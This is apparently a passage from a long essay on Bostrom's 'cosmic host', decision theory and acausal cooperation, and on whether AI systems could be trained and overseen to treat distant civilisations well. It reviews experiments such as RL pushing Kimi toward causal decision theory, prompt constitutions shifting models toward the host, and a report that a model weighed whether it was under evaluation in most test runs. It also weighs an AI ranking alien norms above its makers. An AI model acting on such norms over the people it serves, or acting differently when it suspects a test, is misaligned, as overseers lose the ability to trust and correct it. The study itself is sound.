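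Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, tries to work out some of the norms that civilisations may share. Two people who have to meet in Paris without communicating will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Critch argues that if civilisations of every kind had to say whether stealing is good or bad, and all were trying to give the same answer, they would say "bad". Any civilisation needs some security for its plans and stores. Most could find this short argument, and there is no equally simple argument for "good".

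Critch separates recognising a norm from following it. If 1% of civilisations followed a useful norm and the other 99% had no norm on the subject, everyone could still identify it as the norm. So an AI that correctly identified the norm would have learned little about how its neighbours will behave. Critch also defines stealing as a violation of someone's resource boundaries, so a norm against stealing doesn't settle who may take a galaxy that nobody owns.

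One commenter imagines a civilisation of many AI agents, all aligned to one superintelligence, that has conquered its planet. Its agents shut each other down and reuse the resources whenever that is efficient, so theft may never come up as a moral question. Selection could make such civilisations common among the largest ones, because they waste little on internal rivalry.

### Five assumptions and three routes

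*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) sets out a ladder of assumptions beneath Bostrom's proposal, each resting on those before it:

1. **Rationality:** advanced civilisations reason in ways that we can describe with ideas such as preference and choice.
2. **Coordination:** at least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. **Preferences:** they have stable preferences about the universe beyond their own territory.
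4. **Normativity:** some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to comply.
5. **Discoverability:** a superintelligence could find out what they are.

If each of the five assumptions has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. A sacrifice that helps only if they all hold must then gain about six times what it gives up to be worthwhile. Bostrom thinks that even a small chance of cosmic cooperation justifies some effort, and he is probably right about gestures that take few resources. Giving up most of the reachable galaxies would need much better evidence.

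The last assumption looks especially weak. Bostrom's guesses in the 2022 draft include avoiding harm to things the host cares about, supporting cooperation, and securing resources to put under the control of cosmic norms later. A host that valued untouched space would want nearly the opposite of the third. Language models can't settle the matter either. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes exploratory tests of their attitudes to the host, but models learn about ethics mostly from human writing.

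The same critique identifies three ways in which cosmic norms could form:

| Route | How norms would form | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact** | Neighbours meet and settle on rules that both keep | One side is far stronger, or neither can make credible promises over such distances |
| **Influence** | Civilisations shape what happens in places they don't rule | Conquest is as cheap as influence, or promises aren't credible |
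| **Correlated choice** | Agents that reason alike adopt the same policy without meeting | They reason too differently, or their decision theories are incompatible |

Each of the three routes would produce different norms, and these might conflict. Neighbours in contact would probably agree mainly on borders and weapons, which are the easiest things to check. Defence dominance would help here, because others would have to bargain with a small civilisation that can defend itself. Norms that spread by influence would tend to suit whoever has the most to offer or withhold. Correlated choice could work across the whole universe, but it is the most speculative route, and its norms would cover only agents that reason alike. It also faces DiGiovanni's objection that agents may correlate mainly with those who share their values.

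Some of the largest civilisations might take no part in agreeing on shared norms. One could shut down most of its activity for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, and then reject whatever the others had agreed. If many mature civilisations are outside the host, there is less reason to treat its norms as representing everyone.

### Dominance is not authority

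If the selection thesis is right, the host's members may be dominant because their values favoured expansion. Their agreement would then reflect who came to control the space, and we would need a further reason to think they know what is good.

The answer also depends on how votes are counted. In the earlier example of 1,000 civilisations, those that stay at home would win if each civilisation had one vote, but the pure expander would win if votes were allotted by galaxies held. Bostrom lists several ways to allot votes, including one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy, and says we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us. But then the powerful may decide how much power counts, and a newcomer would have to accept their decision.

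In the 2022 draft, Bostrom asks whether norms made mostly by the strong leave the weak unprotected. He answers that such norms can still protect the weak, because an elite faction may make a deal with ordinary people to defeat its rivals, some powerful individuals are kind, and old norms can develop in unexpected directions. All of these have happened among humans, but they are much less likely among agents whose only aim is growth.

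He also suggests that "wrong", in our language, may refer permanently to what our own norms pick out, much as "water" refers to H₂O even if people on another planet use the word for something else. "Might makes right" would then be false even if the strongest agents all affirmed it. But the host's norms would no longer be part of what we mean by "right", which removes one reason for deferring to them. If they are part of what we mean, pure expanders could make growth right by becoming dominant.

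The host's superior knowledge is a better reason to defer, though selection weakens it. Suppose the AI gives a 10% chance that growth for its own sake is good. Civilisations selected for growth would endorse it with probability 95% if it were good and 90% if it were not, so learning that they endorse it raises the AI's estimate only to 10.5%. Endorsement by a billion more such civilisations would add almost nothing if the same pressure shaped them all. A norm that makes its holders give up territory is more informative. If expansionist civilisations would keep such a norm 30% of the time if it were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong, learning that they keep it would raise the AI's estimate that it is right from 50% to 86%. An AI that wanted moral advice from the host should therefore give most weight to views that selection can't easily explain.

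### A host of pure expanders

Suppose every member of the host is a pure expander. None of them cares what happens in places it can't reach, so an AI here has nothing to offer distant members and nothing to fear from them. It only needs to consider its neighbours, which might share rules against wars that shrink both sides, or a convention for dividing empty space. The AI would have good reason to follow such norms to keep the peace.

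The AI would have no moral reason to go further and help the expanders grow. The passengers who want the window open will sleep badly if someone closes it, and their comfort matters. But pure expanders may have no experiences at all, and if they do, their welfare may not depend on growth. The AI could care about that welfare while rejecting their aim.

### A host that wants space left empty

The case is harder if the host asks newcomers to stay at home and leave the rest of space empty. The request might come from civilisations that follow the same rule and want to protect young species or untouched galaxies, or from incumbents who already hold millions of galaxies and want the rest for themselves. In Bostrom's train example, everyone in the compartment has to sleep in the same cold air, whereas these incumbents would be asking others to accept a restriction that they had escaped by arriving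 first.

Selection makes the self-serving version more likely, since civilisations that had always left space empty would not hold much of it. Such civilisations could still dominate by policing everyone else, but an AI would want evidence that they kept the rule themselves, and at cosmic distances that evidence might take millions of years to arrive. Critch's norms don't help much, because confining a civilisation to its own star system neither destroys it nor crosses its boundary.

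If nobody else settled the reachable region in the meantime, we could lose little by complying for a while, because the region shrinks very slowly. The AI could use that time to look for evidence that the host exists, follows its own rule and cares whether we follow it. Promising to stay at home forever would give up far more, which would be especially hard to justify if the only evidence for the rule was an argument about what a host might want.

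### The prudential case

Someone who denies that the host has any moral authority may still want to obey it for the sake of reward or safety, as people pay protection money to a gang they despise. This argument is strongest for a simulator or a powerful neighbour, and weak for a distant civilisation that can't tell whether we complied. The possibility of hosts with opposite wishes can also cancel the expected gain from obeying. Suppose leaving space empty loses the AI 1 unit of value, and there is a 4% chance of a host that would reward this with 50 units. The expected gain is 2 − 1 = 1. If there is also a 3% chance of a host that wants newcomers to develop their region and would punish the AI by 50 units for failing to, the expected gain falls to 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5.

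A prudent AI would therefore act in ways that most possible hosts would welcome, such as keeping promises, not attacking others and avoiding irreversible damage. Decent people would want most of this from an AI anyway. When demands are more specific, the AI usually can't tell which host to please. Demands backed by threats also raise a bargaining problem, because strangers have a reason to make demands of an AI known to obey any sufficiently powerful stranger.

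Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty and may disappear as a civilisation learns more. An AI that behaved well only because it might be in a simulation could stop if it became confident that it wasn't. People who want their AI to treat weaker civilisations decently should therefore want it to care about those civilisations for their own sake.

### Whether such an AI still acts for humanity

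Deference is compatible with acting for humanity if people would choose it on reflection. They might, since many people already try to live by standards they didn't make, and some would be glad to belong to a wider moral community. But an AI that adopted the host's norms because it found Bostrom's argument convincing, whatever people thought of the argument, would no longer be acting for humanity.

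The host's preferences and human interests can diverge widely. Bostrom says the host might prefer a new AI that wants only modest resources, which would often favour human values, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. But if alignment usually fails in the same direction everywhere, and most of the host consists of the resulting AIs, the host may prefer that our alignment fails too. Developers who deferred to that preference would deliberately build an AI that didn't serve people. An AI that shuts itself down to please the host raises a similar problem. Bostrom presents the shutdown as limiting the harm the AI could do to the host, but humanity might lose its main protection because of an AI's guess about beings it had never observed.

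In the 2022 draft, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI complies with cosmic norms but also cherishes and looks after its makers. He thinks a small share of resources might do a lot for them, and one galaxy out of 20 billion would indeed be more than everyone alive could use. However, this protects the makers only if the norms allow it, because an AI that ranked the norms above its makers would give up even that galaxy if the host objected.

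It would be safer to let people decide how much to defer. The AI could tell them what it had learned about other civilisations' norms, and treat those norms as evidence about ethics and about how others will react. Critch encourages readers to take time to decide whether they want such norms to affect their judgement at all. He expects the norms to allow for that time, since hardly anyone would want rules that newcomers couldn't discover in time to obey.

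## Whether training can instil such a policy

If people decided how an AI should treat agents it knows almost nothing about, developers would still have to train a model to act that way. The policy might be to help correlated strangers a little, refuse most threats and leave the largest questions to later reflection. Much of training works by scoring what a model does, but nobody can ever score it on how a civilisation in an unreachable galaxy responded. The model has to get its attitude to such agents from something else, such as human raters' judgements, games against other AIs, or its training text.

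### Scoring the act or the outcome

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries only to get the highest possible score from an overseer. The overseer, which may be a person or a program, scores each act by how good it expects the results to be. The overseer may use one decision theory to score acts while the agent uses another to choose the act it expects to score best.

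In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time, the open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the overseer counts the winnings afterwards and gives that number as the score, the agent's decision theory determines the choice, and the overseer's makes no difference. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, because this adds $1,000 whatever the closed box holds. An agent that follows EDT takes only the closed box, because it expects $900,000 from doing so and $101,000 from taking both.

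Now suppose the winnings go into an investment the overseer never sees, so the overseer knows only which boxes the agent took. An overseer that follows EDT scores taking the closed box alone at 900,000 and taking both boxes at 101,000. One that follows CDT treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, so it scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking the closed box alone. Since the score now depends only on the act, an agent following either theory picks the option the overseer scores higher.

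Oesterheld lists decisions that correlate with those of far-away agents among the cases where the overseer can judge only the act. So any score for helping a distant civilisation reflects only the overseer's opinion of what the help is evidence of. Raters who find evidential cooperation absurd will train it out of a model, even one that started with EDT, while raters who accept it too readily will train a model to give away resources for nothing.

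An overseer who believes in CDT has to give scores she knows are inaccurate if she wants to train the agent to take both boxes. Once the agent has taken only the closed box, she agrees that it has probably won $1 million, since the predictor is usually right. But if she scores the act accordingly, she trains the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

Developers who want to leave these judgements to the overseer must therefore have it score each act before it learns anything new about the results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the results, developers have to get both the overseer's and the agent's decision theories right. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that has finished learning about its world and already follows CDT or EDT. It doesn't show which of these theories training produces.

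### What learning from results favours

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial answer for "value-based" learners, which estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In the environments it studies, the reward can depend on both the agent's general policy and its current action. For example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which day it is, careful driving may look better. But once people know that all cars of this type are careful, they cut in front of them, and the advantage shrinks.

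In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes only the closed box with probability x, and the predictor puts 10 in that box with the same probability. The open box holds 5. Taking one box then pays 10x on average, and taking both pays 10x + 5. For any given x, taking both pays 5 more, so the agent learns to do it more often. But its average payoff is 5 + 5x, which falls from 10 to 5 as x falls from 1 to 0, so the agent ends up with the worst available policy even though it correctly identifies which action pays more at every stage.

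Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy at all, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best one for an agent with that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means defecting. A learner can therefore end up acting as CDT recommends although nobody gave it a decision theory. (In some environments it never settles.)

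The proof depends on the learner continuing to experiment. If it never tries taking both boxes, it never discovers the extra 5 and can go on taking only the closed one. This suggests that the order of training matters. A model that reliably cooperates with its copies before it starts learning from games might continue to cooperate, while one that occasionally defects will learn that defecting earns more reward.

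### How current models answer

DTBench (Oesterheld et al., 2024) is a set of questions that measures how well language models understand decision theory and which theories they favour. Its capability questions ask, for example, what EDT recommends in a given situation, while its attitude questions ask what the model itself would do. More capable models tend to favour EDT. Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* The correlation between capability and rejecting CDT is about 0.8 across developers, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

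Nobody knows what causes this. Better reasoners may find the case against CDT convincing. Alternatively, newer models may have learned from more text influenced by LessWrong, an online forum where many people reject CDT, or they may be giving the answers they expect their developers to like. If the cause is better reasoning, the preference should carry over to unfamiliar problems, whereas a preference copied from a forum might disappear when a problem doesn't resemble those discussed there.

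Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, gives an example in which an assistant is checking a user's machine learning program and notices that it will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. When asked whether the assistant must warn the user, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. The benchmark counts this as favouring CDT, but someone who rejects CDT could easily think that the user doesn't need to be told.

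DTBench also rarely separates EDT from functional and updateless theories. This distinction matters for an AI that deals with threats or predicts other agents, because under EDT the AI can lose influence by learning too much. Models usually name a functional or updateless theory when asked directly which theory is best.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, cooperated more as similarity rose, and cooperated every time above a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell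 back to zero at higher levels.

These models' written reasoning nearly always included their own payoff and hardly ever the total for both players, so kindness mostly does not explain their choices. As similarity rose, the reasoning more often included the argument that a similar player would choose as they did, in up to 96% of cases.

A similarity of 60% doesn't specify what the other player does the other 40% of the time. Most models that considered this assumed the other player would defect. With the payoffs from the earlier game against a near-copy, cooperating is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and defecting is worth 0, so the model should cooperate. A few assumed the other player would do the opposite of what they did. Defecting is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the model should defect. Two models that both accept EDT can disagree because they interpret the 60% differently.

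Two of the results are discouraging for evidential cooperation with distant agents. Cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players, and this kind of cooperation involves enormous numbers of them. Some models also cooperated for poor reasons. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An AI that cooperates at the mere mention of similarity would help agents whose choices are unrelated to its own.

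### Training Kimi against its own copies

A 2026 experiment tested whether playing games against copies can change a model's opinions about decision theory as well as its moves. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. The model played the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself, with the same payoffs as before: each player gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets +2 and the other gets −1.

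For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the average for the group. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate:

| | Grade | Compared with the group's average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Each cooperator** | (7 × 1 + 8 × −1) / 15 = −0.07 | −0.57 |
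| **Each defector** | (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07 | +0.57 |

Training therefore makes defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture of cooperation and defection, because a defector's grade is always 17/15, or about 1.13, above a cooperator's. Training changes nothing only if all 16 answers agree, much as Bell and colleagues' learner can keep taking one box if it never tries taking both.

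Yet the model's overall score falls. If it cooperates with probability x, and its copy independently does the same, it earns x points on average. Always cooperating would earn 1, but training pushes x towards 0. This happens because the grading compares each answer with a fixed pool of others. CDT makes the same comparison, in which one player changes its choice and everyone else's stays the same.

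The researchers used 32 prompts, chosen because Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied between them, and trained Kimi until its behaviour stopped changing, which took 70 steps. In one prompt, two vendors each had to hold their price or cut it, and the other vendor was an instance of the same model given the same sheet. At the first training step, Kimi reasoned that cutting was better whatever the other vendor did. It then wavered at length before concluding that a copy would choose as it did, and held its price.

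After training Kimi, the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. On 130 attitude questions from DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net change of 22 answers was about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had originally agreed only with EDT. Most of these questions were not about the game Kimi had practised, so the training had also changed its answers to abstract questions.

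Kimi's new opinion was not very consistent. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, its "yes" answers rose from 0 out of 20 before training to 18 out of 20 after. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered "yes", before or after training. It seems to have come to agree with people on the forum that cooperation is rational while working out what they think. Kimi had apparently learned to give one argument first, but could still find the other when the question brought up the forum's views.

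A commenter who prefers functional decision theory objects that the theory probably recommends defecting in this set-up anyway. One defence of this objection treats the reinforcement as the real payoff. Within each group, the amounts by which answers beat or miss the average always add up to zero, so copies can't gain as a group by cooperating. But the prompts describe the game in points, and two copies earn more points if both cooperate. Whether training taught Kimi an error therefore depends on whether it should have been pursuing reinforcement or points.

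The objection matters less for the change in Kimi's general opinions. A model that learned only to defect in one odd game would be no worse a partner elsewhere, but one that came to believe in CDT might refuse to cooperate with any distant agent. The commenter suggests that this change too could have a simpler explanation, since people usually associate defecting in a prisoner's dilemma with CDT. A model that learns to defect may therefore start to name CDT as its theory without having changed how it reasons. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

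The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible, in a simplified set-up designed to make it easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on this exact game. Models may well get far more training in other multi-agent settings, but the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier there. Developers might also be able to cancel that pressure by training models towards the decision theory they want. The researchers propose that one team try to produce the effect in realistic training while another tries to prevent it.

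I think the result is worrying mainly because nobody would have to intend it. A company might have good commercial reasons to train many copies of a model to compete with one another, and this could change how the model later treats distant civilisations without anyone having considered that effect.

### Writing the policy down

Some developers give their models a written constitution that describes how the model should behave and why. Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention decision theory, but some readers see a related idea in its promises to treat Claude fairly, which they interpret as Anthropic trying to act as it would want Claude to act in return. Even on that reading, the promises give a model little guidance on how to treat agents it will never meet.

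*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports what happened when a researcher wrote such instructions. The researcher started with 37 clauses modelled on an early Anthropic constitution. Language models then amended each clause from the viewpoints of six imaginary delegates. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five delegates represented schools of human ethics, such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented Bostrom's cosmic host. The amendments were then merged into two constitutions, one for an AI that gives the host a 10% chance of existing and one for an AI that gives it a 90% chance.

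The researcher placed these documents in the models' prompts and asked them to choose in 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Each scenario let the model put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's norms first. A third constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only general advice about choosing policies that would work well if many agents adopted them. The table gives the change in how often three models put the host first, in percentage points, compared with having no constitution:

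| Model | 90% constitution | Policy advice only |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | +17 | +25 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | +12 | +26 |
| **OLMo 3.1 32B (instruct version)** | +7 | +20 |

For the two Gemini models, this is some evidence that the advice about policies mattered more than the discussion of aliens. The 10% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 15 points the other way, so the model was also sensitive to how likely the document made the host seem. But unlike the 90% version, the policy-only constitution had no instruction to put preventing severe suffering above everything else, and that alone could have led models to choose the host more often.

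Claude models responded differently to the 90% constitution. Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, while reducing suffering gained 15 points and the host gained 4. Sonnet 4.5 moved 10 points towards the host and 5 towards reducing suffering. Opus 4.6 hardly changed, with the host gaining 3 points. GPT-5.1 chose the host less often than before. The same text can therefore push models towards different goals, depending on the priorities set by their earlier training.

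On DTBench's attitude questions, the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards EDT by 29 points, Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by 6. Opus 4.5 became more sympathetic to EDT but remained almost as unwilling as before to put the host first. This makes sense, since someone can accept evidential reasoning and still doubt that a host exists or that its wishes matter. A developer might be able to train either sympathy to EDT or willingness to put the host first without the other.

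In one scenario, cooperating with the host meant tolerating the intense suffering of trillions of simulated minds. Several models cooperated when they had no constitution but refused under the 90% constitution because of its rule about suffering. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering argued that tolerating torture would destroy the basis for cooperation, because agents elsewhere that adopted the same policy would come to treat suffering as acceptable. The version that answers immediately still cooperated. Written principles can conflict in cases that the people who wrote them never imagined, and how a model resolves the conflict may depend on whether it reasons before answering.

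The evidence is thin. Most results come from three runs of the 30 scenarios, or 90 answers, so Opus 4.6's shift of 3 points amounts to about three answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's 17 points to about fifteen. Language models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions. The study also lacked a control document of similar length and structure with subtly scrambled content. The researcher suggests this test, which would help show whether models followed the reasoning or only picked up the tone.

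Putting a document in a prompt doesn't instil a policy either. In two panel discussions between models, Gemini 3 Pro had a constitution that gave the cosmic host roughly a 10% chance, but it argued as if the figure were 90%. In one of the discussions, it accused the models that corrected it of hallucinating. In a long debate, a copy of Claude Opus 4.1 instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had given up that position after about 22 turns. In the earlier tests of surrogate goals, instructions also worked poorly, and training on examples worked much better. Constitutions might have larger and more lasting effects if developers trained models on them, but nobody has done this with one about the cosmic host.

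### Carrying a principle to new cases

The model will have to apply what developers teach it to situations unlike any in its training. An AI that learned to be fair to customers and other software agents may one day have to be fair to a civilisation that wants only to grow.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how far the text a model first learns from affects its later conduct. They trained fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly from the web, and varied what the text said about AI. In some versions, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well, or badly. The models then answered questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Some questions came from topics that the synthetic documents covered, while the others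 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action:

| What the model read about AI | Topics with matching documents | Topics without |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Web text with most mentions of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs** | 51% | 40% |
| **Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs** | 9% | 6% |

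Only the good examples carried over to the other topics. Much of the benefit remained after further training to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of the first stage of training gave most of the improvement, so a developer could try this without retraining a model from scratch.

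A developer could similarly write millions of stories in which AIs keep promises to strangers, refuse extortion and consult people before making irrevocable commitments. But the experiment's topics without matching documents were still about familiar dangers such as deception and the pursuit of power, and the questions had the same two-option format. Generalising to those topics is a much smaller step than generalising from office work to a border between galaxies. The experiment also measured which answer a model picks, not how it would act given thousands of years to think of reasons for an exception.

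Later training can also weaken the effects of earlier training. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs became slightly more likely to choose misaligned actions after the conversation training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples at that stage, which were mainly about people misusing a model, not about a model seeking power. If training on a related subject has this effect, training in competitive games might do more damage to a policy of cooperating with strangers, since it would reward the opposite behaviour.

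Some parts of the policy require a model to generalise further from its training than others. Software agents already make agreements, receive demands from other agents and decide when to ask a person for help. Developers can therefore train a model to keep its word, resist extortion and consult people before committing itself, and can check in ordinary use whether it does. These habits would also be useful at a border with another civilisation. But no everyday task resembles deciding how much of a galaxy to devote to the values of strangers whose decisions are correlated with the model's own. To train that decision, developers have only text and the opinions of raters, who could never see its results.

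This seems to favour teaching the AI to leave the most speculative decisions to people, at least at first, including the choice of decision theory. To train for this, developers could ask a model ordinary philosophical questions and reward it for presenting each theory's best arguments and saying which of its conclusions depend on the choice of theory. They could also repeat the questions after each round of competitive training, since Kimi's opinions changed within 70 steps.

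## Whether anyone could oversee such a policy

Even if developers trained an AI to treat unknown agents as people wanted, someone would still have to check that the training had worked and correct the AI if it hadn't. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides this work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An audit needs a standard to judge the model by, monitoring helps only if someone can step in, and an investigation starts from a visible failure. All three conditions may be missing for a policy towards distant civilisations.

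### No result ever comes back

A bank finds out within a few years whether its AI approves bad loans. But if an AI uses a tenth of a galaxy to promote the values of strangers it can never observe, nobody will ever find out whether strangers elsewhere did anything similar for humanity, so nobody could tell from the results whether the decision was wise.

An AI's good record on other questions is only limited evidence that it has correctly estimated how strongly its choices correlate with those of distant strangers. Suppose two AIs have forecast elections and experiments equally well, but one thinks this correlation is a fifth as strong as the correlation with its allies' choices, and the other thinks it is a five-hundredth as strong. Both consider a policy of exchanging favours in which the benefit of receiving a favour is 50 times the burden of giving one. By the two-group test, with groups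 of equal size, the first AI should join because it needs a ratio above 5, and the second should not because it needs a ratio above 500, but no observation will show which estimate is right.

At a border, the AI does get some feedback on its policy, because it can see whether its neighbour keeps a treaty. But the first meeting with a neighbour may be hundreds of millions of years away, and the AI would get no practice beforehand.

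### No agreed standard for a good choice

Even complete knowledge of the results might not settle whether a choice was good. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying ‘wisdom’*, uses the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas on which our views meet two conditions:

1. They affect what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake.
2. Nobody can clearly verify, by any objective test, that one view is more correct than another.

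Decision theory is an example. Under causal decision theory, giving a galaxy to unreachable strangers wastes it, while under evidential decision theory, refusing might be the mistake. No experiment can show which theory is right. DiGiovanni's list also includes anthropics, the standards for rational belief, how to act when there are possibilities one hasn't thought of, and what counts as progress in philosophy.

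He illustrates the problem with a dialogue between two copies of an aligned AI that has mastered every skill that can be learned from objective feedback. One copy asks what they should do about acausal trade. The other suggests doing whatever is best for their values under the most reasonable decision theory and probabilities, but can't say what "most reasonable" means. They consider asking more copies of themselves, then realise that they are the ones humans left to work it out.

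One copy then estimates a 0.213 chance that some distant agents that value pointy shapes reason as it does. When asked why anyone should trust the method behind this number, it cites the method's good forecasting record. The other copy asks why success in those forecasts is a reason to use the method here. They finally decide to look up their developers' views and idealise them, but they don't know what "idealise" means either.

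DiGiovanni argues that an AI can be friendly to people, and excellent at everything they can check, while holding views on these concepts that people would reject on reflection. Those views would shape its successors' decisions, so the first AIs that people defer to need the right starting attitudes, or the result could be "garbage in, garbage out". For example, an AI might commit itself to whatever its wisest self would have wanted at the start, and define that self by how it assigned prior probabilities. If the AI later decides that rational belief doesn't work that way, the commitment still binds it to the old view.

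This shows that the starting point matters, but people may not be able to choose a good one yet. DiGiovanni mostly raises questions, and says existing proposals for handling uncertainty about such standards all seem quite unsatisfactory.

### Choices that nobody can undo

People might tolerate some bad decisions from an AI if it could reverse them. But it can't restore galaxies it has burned for fuel or release itself from a binding promise. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it also can't regain the influence it loses by learning what another agent has decided.

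Some irreversible steps hardly look like decisions. For example, an AI that simulates a possible trading partner at length gives that partner a reason to commit to harsh terms, because the partner can expect the AI to see the commitment and adapt to it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice worries about conflict with Bob and binds herself to accept any offer above 20%. She hadn't yet thought of Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers, which would have given her more bargaining power.

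Doing nothing can be irreversible too, since a galaxy the AI leaves alone may go to someone else.

### Settlers beyond correction

Settlers in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would wait 5 million years for the answer to a question they sent home. People at home could send new instructions without waiting for questions. If a probe travels D light years at a fraction v of light speed, a signal that leaves with it arrives

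D × (1/v − 1)

years earlier. At 0.99 of light speed, people would have about 25,000 years after the launch to change their minds and still reach Andromeda before the probe did. For a galaxy a billion light years away they would have about 10 million years, ignoring the expansion of space.

But they would be writing those instructions without knowing what the settlers would find. Any policy that depends on local discoveries is therefore in effect fixed at launch, including how to treat a neighbour nobody knew about. Settlers can hold an empty galaxy while they wait 5 million years for advice, but a neighbour at the border may act before the advice arrives.

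Letting the settlers take corrections from home also creates a weakness, because anyone who seizes or imitates the transmitter can give them orders. The settlers would have to judge whether a message was genuine and whether its senders still spoke for humanity. The expansion of space will eventually carry most galaxies beyond the reach of any new signal from home.

Settlers that can revise their policy, as open-minded updateless agents do, could correct some mistakes themselves, but nobody at home could check those revisions in time to stop a bad one.

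### Leaving the questions to later minds

The natural reply to DiGiovanni is that an aligned AI doesn't have to start with the right answers. If its decision theory lets others exploit it or stops it from cooperating, a more capable AI should notice the flaw and fix it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope, which it calls a "basin of good deference". If the first AIs are sufficiently aligned, competent and wise, they will make their successors more so, and the early flaws will shrink. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that such AIs would manage the risks they face, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over rivals.

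That estimate concerns dangers such as rival AI projects and engineered weapons. Redwood Research expects evidence to resolve many expert disagreements about these dangers, but evidence may never resolve a disagreement about anthropics. Redwood also wants people to keep control of long-run choices, including what happens to the rest of the universe. Someone can therefore favour handing safety research to AIs soon without letting them decide this policy.

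Finnveden argues that future decision-makers will be better placed to act on evidential cooperation because they will know much more about what values exist elsewhere and will be the ones deciding what to do with the universe. Until then, he would focus on helping humanity become healthy and philosophically competent, and on avoiding irreparable mistakes.

Some flaws might survive any amount of self-improvement, however. Suppose two agents must split $10. One follows causal decision theory and proposes the split. The other has predicted this and committed to refusing anything below $9.99. The first agent offers $9.99, since keeping a penny is better than getting nothing. If it builds a successor to make the offer, it reasons that the other agent's policy is already fixed and that a tougher successor would get nothing. So it builds one that also offers $9.99, and sees no flaw to correct.

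An AI far ahead of every rival on Earth might never meet anyone here who could do this to it, but a civilisation that grew up elsewhere and predicted it correctly still could. Leaving most answers to the future still seems right, because people today know so little, but they have to choose the attitudes the first AIs start with. It might be enough for developers to aim for an AI that avoids acts that make sense only under a decision theory people might reject, and that helps people work out which theory they accept.

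### Models that suspect a test

To find out whether an AI has such attitudes, testers would have to invent encounters and see how it responds. A model asked to negotiate with a fleet from Andromeda will probably guess that it is in a test, since models already suspect this in more ordinary settings. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

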